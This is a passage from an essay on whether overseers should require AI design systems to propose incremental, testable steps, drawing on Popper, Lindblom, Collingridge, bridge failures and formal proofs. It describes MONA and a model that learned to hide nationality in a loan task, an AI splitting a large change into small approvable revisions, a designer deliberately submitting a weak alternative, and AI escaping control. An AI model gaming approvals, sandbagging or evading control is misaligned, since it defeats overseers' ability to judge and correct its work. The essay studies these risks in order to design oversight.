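"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" (2025) didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, on the grounds that they could do only limited harm. MONA may also reduce performance. A system trained with it would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players in 2016 but turned out to be brilliant. An AI designer could similarly miss an excellent catalyst if no overseer could see why it should work.

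In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the system quickly learned to hide nationality again. If developers rewarded a designer's early proposals according to how later builds turned out, they could bring back the same incentive to prepare tricks. At hold points, they could still use those results to decide whether to continue, and let the designer read the data from build 1 before it proposes build 2.

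## Should overseers require incremental designs?

Overseers could make staged proposals compulsory for all AI designs, for some or for none. The argument for a general rule has four premises:

1. Overseers can't reliably judge a leapfrog design on paper.
2. They can judge an incremental design by testing it.
3. The results of one test carry over to the next step.
4. The tests and the delay cost less than the failures they prevent.

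If all four premises are true, overseers should require AI systems to propose small steps. The list is a reconstruction, because no author seems to have set out the whole argument for AI systems that produce designs. But since the 1940s, philosophers and political scientists have debated similar premises in asking whether governments should change society gradually or all at once.

### Can anyone judge a leap on paper?

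The philosopher Karl Popper defended something like the first premise in a 1940 lecture. The blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted it in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, partly to criticize programmers who want to tear everything down and start again. Popper contrasted the "utopian engineer", who draws a blueprint of an ideal society and tries to build it, with the "piecemeal engineer", who looks for the worst existing evils and reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance. He thought almost nobody could judge a utopian blueprint, because knowledge of facts comes from experience and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding whole societies.

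He expected the reply that mechanical engineers plan entire factories in advance. He answered that they can because they have already made many small mistakes on earlier machines, and that their plans are reliable only within the range of that experience. No manufacturer would start producing a new engine from a blueprint alone, "even if it were drawn by the greatest expert". The same applies to an AI system that designs better than any person. It will make fewer mistakes, but skill can't replace a measurement that nobody has taken, such as how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons.

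The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a different reason for small changes, which was that large ones need more analysis. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to control inflation. The official could rank every relevant value and compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls, or could choose a simple goal, such as stable prices, and compare only a few policies. University of Utah's *Muddling Through* contrasts the two methods and calls the second "successive limited comparisons". An overseer who compares a proposed plant with a working one saves effort in a similar way, because only the differences need close study.

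The first premise holds for most first-of-a-kind designs, but not for every large change. Engineers can often calculate how a new bridge will behave, and one chemical plant in Merrow's database succeeded even though its design went straight from the bench to full size. Whether the premise holds depends on how much about the design is unknown, and the size of the change is only a rough guide to that.

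### Proof as a substitute for testing

Software is now the clearest exception to the first premise. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

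A proof can cover far more than a test. Claude's no-crash proofs cover inputs of less than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them because a computer checks each step. People only need to understand what the proofs establish and what they assume. This makes a design much easier to judge, even if an AI system wrote it and no person could have.

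The weak point of the proofs is their assumptions. They apply to 239 specified entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. They show that the programs won't crash or misuse memory, but the programs could still give wrong answers.

For a chemical plant, the model would have to include the chemistry. Someone could have proved that T2's cooling system could handle the intended reaction without discovering the second, more violent one. Proof is more useful for the plant's control software. An AI designer could prove that the program always signals the cooling valve to open when a sensor reads above 180°C, but engineers would still have to test whether the valve sticks.

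Better simulations have the same limit, but they can reduce the number of builds needed. If a simulation has correctly predicted several builds, including at least one with a new step, overseers have reason to allow a larger step next time rather than keep a permanent limit on step size.

### Can a small test settle the question?

Popper's utopian engineer also objects to the second premise. He argues that a trial of socialism in one factory or village would teach little, so the experiment has to include the whole of society. Popper agreed that an isolated village was a poor test, but he denied that a smaller experiment must be a complete society in miniature. He recommended changing one institution at a time in an ordinary society, since this shows how the changed institution works alongside the others.

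Chemical engineers have the same choice. They can build a pilot plant, which runs the whole process at small scale, or install one new reactor in a working plant. The working plant is a better test of heat removal and real feeds, but a failure there may cost more because it can stop the whole plant.

Some innovations work only together, so changing one at a time would never show their value. A shipping container saves little money unless the ships, cranes and lorries can all handle it. If overseers tested only the container, they would reject it. Testing a small version of the whole system may solve this problem, though Popper's advice doesn't. In 1956 the American businessman Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. He changed many things at once, but only for one ship on one route in ordinary trade.

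A rule could therefore let a designer exceed the limit on new steps when those steps can't work separately and the build is small. The designer should have to show why the steps can't work separately, or any designer could claim the exception. Overseers would also have to accept that the cause of a failure will be harder to find.

Some designs have no useful small version, so engineers have to test the parts separately or rely on calculation, as they did with the Saturn V and the first reactors. The second premise fails completely for an AI system that would misbehave only when it could take power.

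### Getting stuck on a second-best design

Lindblom's method saves effort by ignoring most alternatives, so it can miss the best one. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a summary of his work written for transport planners, also mentions the risk of thinking small.

Suppose a company recovers 70 percent of its solvent by distillation and could gradually improve this to 85 percent. A membrane would recover only 50 percent at first but could eventually reach 95 percent. An AI designer that always proposes the best next improvement will stay with distillation and never learn that the membrane could do better.

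A rule requiring incremental designs needn't cause that, because it doesn't limit how much a design differs from current practice. A completely new idea can start at the bench, where a failure costs little. But overseers would have to judge early builds by what engineers learn from them. If each build had to outperform the existing plant, overseers would reject the membrane at the first hold point.

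The rule can still favour familiar designs. A company in a hurry will tend to choose distillation over the membrane, because distillation tests can continue from the latest build while the membrane needs a new series. Overseers or funders who want to avoid this could reserve part of the testing budget for new approaches.

### Bridges that grew until they fell

The third premise is that the results of one test carry over to the next step. Paul Sibly and A.C. Walker found a dangerous exception in their 1977 study of 143 structural accidents. In several major bridge failures, engineers had used an accepted type of design successfully for years, and then a new bridge of that type collapsed. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, gives the causes:

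| Bridge | Year of collapse | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron beams twisted and buckled |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | The design didn't allow for enough wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Parts under compression buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Wind set up growing movements in the deck |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel plates buckled |

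Sibly and Walker argued that a factor that was minor in the early bridges became decisive as later ones grew. Suppose that wind-driven movement uses up 1 percent of the first bridge's safety margin, and that this share rises with the cube of the length. If each new bridge is 1.5 times as long as the last, the share rises to 3.4 percent, then 11, then 38, and reaches 130 percent in the fifth bridge, which collapses. An inspector who only checked whether each bridge stood would see four successes and expect a fifth. Measuring the movement would let the inspector predict the collapse, because the share of the margin it uses more than triples with each bridge.

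Real engineers had such warnings. Before the Tacoma Narrows bridge fell, wind had caused small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive movements in the Thousand Islands Bridge. The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector who approved the Dee Bridge disliked its type of construction, and practically admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

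The Tacoma Narrows Bridge also shows that a large design change can look like a small one. Two suspension bridges already had longer spans, so a rule that limited only length would have allowed it. But its span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. Designers had also stopped using the stiffening trusses and diagonal cables that John Roebling, designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, had relied on to control movement in the wind. These features had worked so well that later engineers forgot why they were there. Under a rule for incremental design, overseers should therefore count removing a part as a new step.

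A full-size test can miss the problem too. In Paris, 150 people danced on the Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge, before it opened in 1999, to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations. The bridge passed, but it swayed so much on opening day that it had to close. People push sideways as well as down when they walk, and the sideways push repeats at half the rate of their footsteps. Once the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. London's Millennium Bridge closed for the same reason the next year, three days after it opened.

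This evidence shows that a chain of successful steps can end in disaster, but not how often it does. Sibly started from collapses, so his cases leave out types of bridge that grew without trouble. The failures came about 30 years apart, and Sibly and Walker suggested, only as a point for discussion, that this might be how long engineers take to forget what the previous generation knew. Petroski had expected a cable-stayed bridge to fail around 2000, and when none did, he counted the two swaying footbridges as the next failures in the series. The 30-year pattern is weak evidence if it can be adjusted this easily, but the explanation of why bridges fail doesn't depend on it.

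Large changes may even have an advantage, because they make people careful. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) argues that untried designs often succeed because their designers start from fundamentals and take little for granted. After the Tay disaster, engineers built a massive cantilever bridge across the Firth of Forth. The type was unfamiliar at the time, but the bridge succeeded. The Quebec Bridge, also a cantilever, had a main span less than 6 percent longer than the Forth Bridge's, but it collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. A royal commission blamed disorganised work and too little respect for the size of the structure.

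Overseers could respond by asking the designer to list the minor effects that are growing, measure them in each build and predict the size at which each would become dangerous. They could also require a full review from first principles whenever a design has grown tenfold since the last review, however small the individual steps. Neither precaution would catch an effect that nobody had thought to measure, such as the sideways force people exert as they walk.

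### Splitting a large change into small ones

A designer can also exploit small steps. Suppose overseers allow pressure increases of up to 10 percent without a new test, and an AI system submits ten revisions that each raise the pressure by 10 percent. Every revision obeys the rule, but the final pressure is 2.6 times the original and has never been tested. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system rewarded for getting designs approved may learn that small revisions pass.

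This objection is a reconstruction, but T2's larger batches and the US Navy's redesigned frigate followed the same pattern without any AI system.

Overseers can solve most of the problem by measuring every change from the last build that passed a test, not from the last approved document. The ten revisions would then count as a single increase of 160 percent. A change is harder to detect when its parts go to different overseers. For example, one company might design a reactor, another its feed system and a third its controls, each using the same AI system. Someone has to review the combined plant, but there may be no current review that covers all three parts.

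### What delay costs, and what late mistakes cost

The fourth premise compares two costs. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why late mistakes are so expensive. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In 1908, for example, car designs would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

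Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists Collingridge's signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A large chemical plant usually has all four. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find and correct cheaply, and to avoid decisions they couldn't make incrementally.

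Stepwise verification helps with his dilemma by producing some of the knowledge early. It helps less with harms that depend on how many people use a product. Testing a hundred cars in 1908 would have revealed weak brakes, but not smog. Overseers need separate checks as a technology spreads, even if every build has passed its tests.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objects that making designs easy to correct also costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a company has to estimate how often mistakes will happen and how serious they will be, but Collingridge denied that anyone could make such forecasts early on. The chemical industry can partly answer this objection with its records of past plants, but overseers in a new field would have to guess. Croy adds that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem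 is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further and argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that caution can itself be dangerous. Writing in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and people make later ones safer by learning from their faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

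Delay can also cause deaths directly. Suppose a new plant would make a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, and small-scale tests delay it by two years. The delay would lead to 2,000 deaths. If the tests cut the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, they save lives overall only if the disaster would have killed more than 20,000 people. Most chemical accidents kill far fewer, so for a drug this valuable, overseers should test only what they can test quickly.

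But Wildavsky objected to demanding proof before any trial, and stepwise verification consists of trials. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses" (quoted in Short, 1990, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*). His objection would still apply if overseers demanded near-certainty at an early hold point, before a $2 million test. He also warned that guarding against every conceivable risk makes it harder for small organisations to compete. A series of builds that costs $37 million, like the one for the solvent plant, could have this effect.

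Short thinks Wildavsky pays too little attention to who suffers when trials fail. A trial may benefit society as a whole but injure people who never agreed to it and gain nothing from it. Learning from errors also works badly in tightly connected systems, where one failure can set off others before anyone can respond.

For ordinary commercial designs, small steps may cause less delay than they seem to. The solvent plant with three new steps has a 51 percent chance of working. Suppose a full-size plant takes five years to build, as in the RAND sample, and the company tries new designs one at a time until a plant works. If it builds only at full size, it would need 9.8 years on average, because almost half of its plants would fail. If it runs the first three test builds, each lasting a year, it would need 10.3 years on average, because the tests lengthen each attempt but prevent most of the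 failed plants. If each test build took two years, the average would rise to about 15 years.

In a 1979 article, Lindblom similarly argued that a rapid series of small changes can achieve more than an occasional large one, according to Travelwest. A company that triples the size of its plant every two years will have a plant 243 times as large after ten years. A rival that makes a single hundredfold increase in that time will be behind, even if the increase succeeds. The advantage depends on quick steps, so overseers who take a year to review each result can remove it.

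### Rivals who leap

Competition changes the comparison because a company that takes small steps has to outpace its luckiest rival. Suppose three rivals each build the solvent plant at full size, with independent designs that each have a 51 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds in five years is 88 percent, and the careful company would still be a few years from finishing. Together the rivals waste a lot of money, but one may have won the market before the careful company finishes.

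A rule that covers every company in the market removes this pressure. Regulators require phase 2 trials of all drug companies, so none can gain an advantage by skipping them. A rule that covers every country is harder to achieve. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge saw competition between firms or nations as an obstacle to correcting technology, because competitors concentrate on improving the favoured approach and stop exploring others.

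How much this matters depends on who is harmed when a rival's design fails. A country with the rule loses nothing if a foreign company wastes $100 million on a bad plant. But if the foreign company builds an AI system that escapes human control, the rule won't have protected anyone. In that case, overseers need an agreement with the rivals, and until they have one, they may have to consider how much delay at home would help.

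Urgent problems raise a similar difficulty even when there are no rivals. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change seems to require faster and broader change than Collingridge's approach allows. Many small changes can add up to a large one, but Genus and Stirling conclude that the tension remains.

### Alternatives to a general rule

Overseers don't have to choose between a rule for everything and no rule at all.

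| Policy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental designs only | Failures are costly, outsiders may suffer, and small tests are quick and realistic | Delays designs that didn't need testing |
| Incremental designs only where failure is irreversible | Most failures are cheap to correct, but a few would be permanent | People may not recognise an irreversible harm in advance |
| An incremental option beside every leap | Designs are cheap to produce and the overseers can compare them | The designer may submit a poor alternative |
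| Stronger evidence for larger steps | Designs vary widely, and engineers can calculate how many of them will behave | Overseers may accept a persuasive document in place of a test |
| No rule | Failures are cheap and the company bears the loss | Companies often underestimate the risk |

A rule limited to irreversible failures has support from both sides of the older debate. Collingridge wanted people to keep mistakes correctable. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that people need to anticipate dangers they couldn't recover from, though they can react to others as they occur. It is hard to know which failures are irreversible. Leaded petrol must have looked like something companies could withdraw at any time, but the lead had already harmed people by the time they did. Overseers could treat a failure as irreversible unless the designer can show how people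 would detect and undo it.

The duty to submit an incremental option comes closest to Croy's proposal. He thought it unreasonable to require every technology to be easy to correct, but he wanted developers to always include some options that are. The duty suits AI designers particularly well, because asking a company's engineers for two full designs would be expensive, while an AI system may be able to produce the second cheaply. The AI system might make the second design deliberately weak, so overseers could ask a separate AI system to design the incremental option and reward that system only for the quality of its design.

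Under the fourth policy, overseers could base the evidence they require on the expected loss. If they accept an average loss of $1 million per build, a $5 million pilot could go ahead with a 20 percent chance of failure. The limit would be 1 percent for a $100 million plant, and 0.1 percent for a design whose failure could do $1 billion of damage. Calculation alone might show that an established type of bridge meets that standard. It almost certainly couldn't for a first-of-a-kind plant, so the designer would have to run small tests anyway. This policy gives much the same result as the general rule where the first premise holds, and leaves designers free where it doesn't.

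Having no rule makes sense for early protein tests, where failures are cheap and harmless. It can also make sense for a plant whose owner would bear the whole loss. Merrow's data suggest that owners budget too little for this risk, but the money at risk is their own, and overseers may not judge the risk any better.

The right policy for the solvent plant depends on how much it could harm other people. If the solvent is harmless, overseers could ask for an incremental option and let the company choose. If a leak could kill people living nearby, they should require small builds and refuse to let the company trade safety for speed. If the AI system instead proposes to train a more powerful successor that people might be unable to stop, small builds are still worth requiring. But even if those builds succeed, overseers should refuse permission until they have evidence about how the successor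 will behave once it could defeat them.
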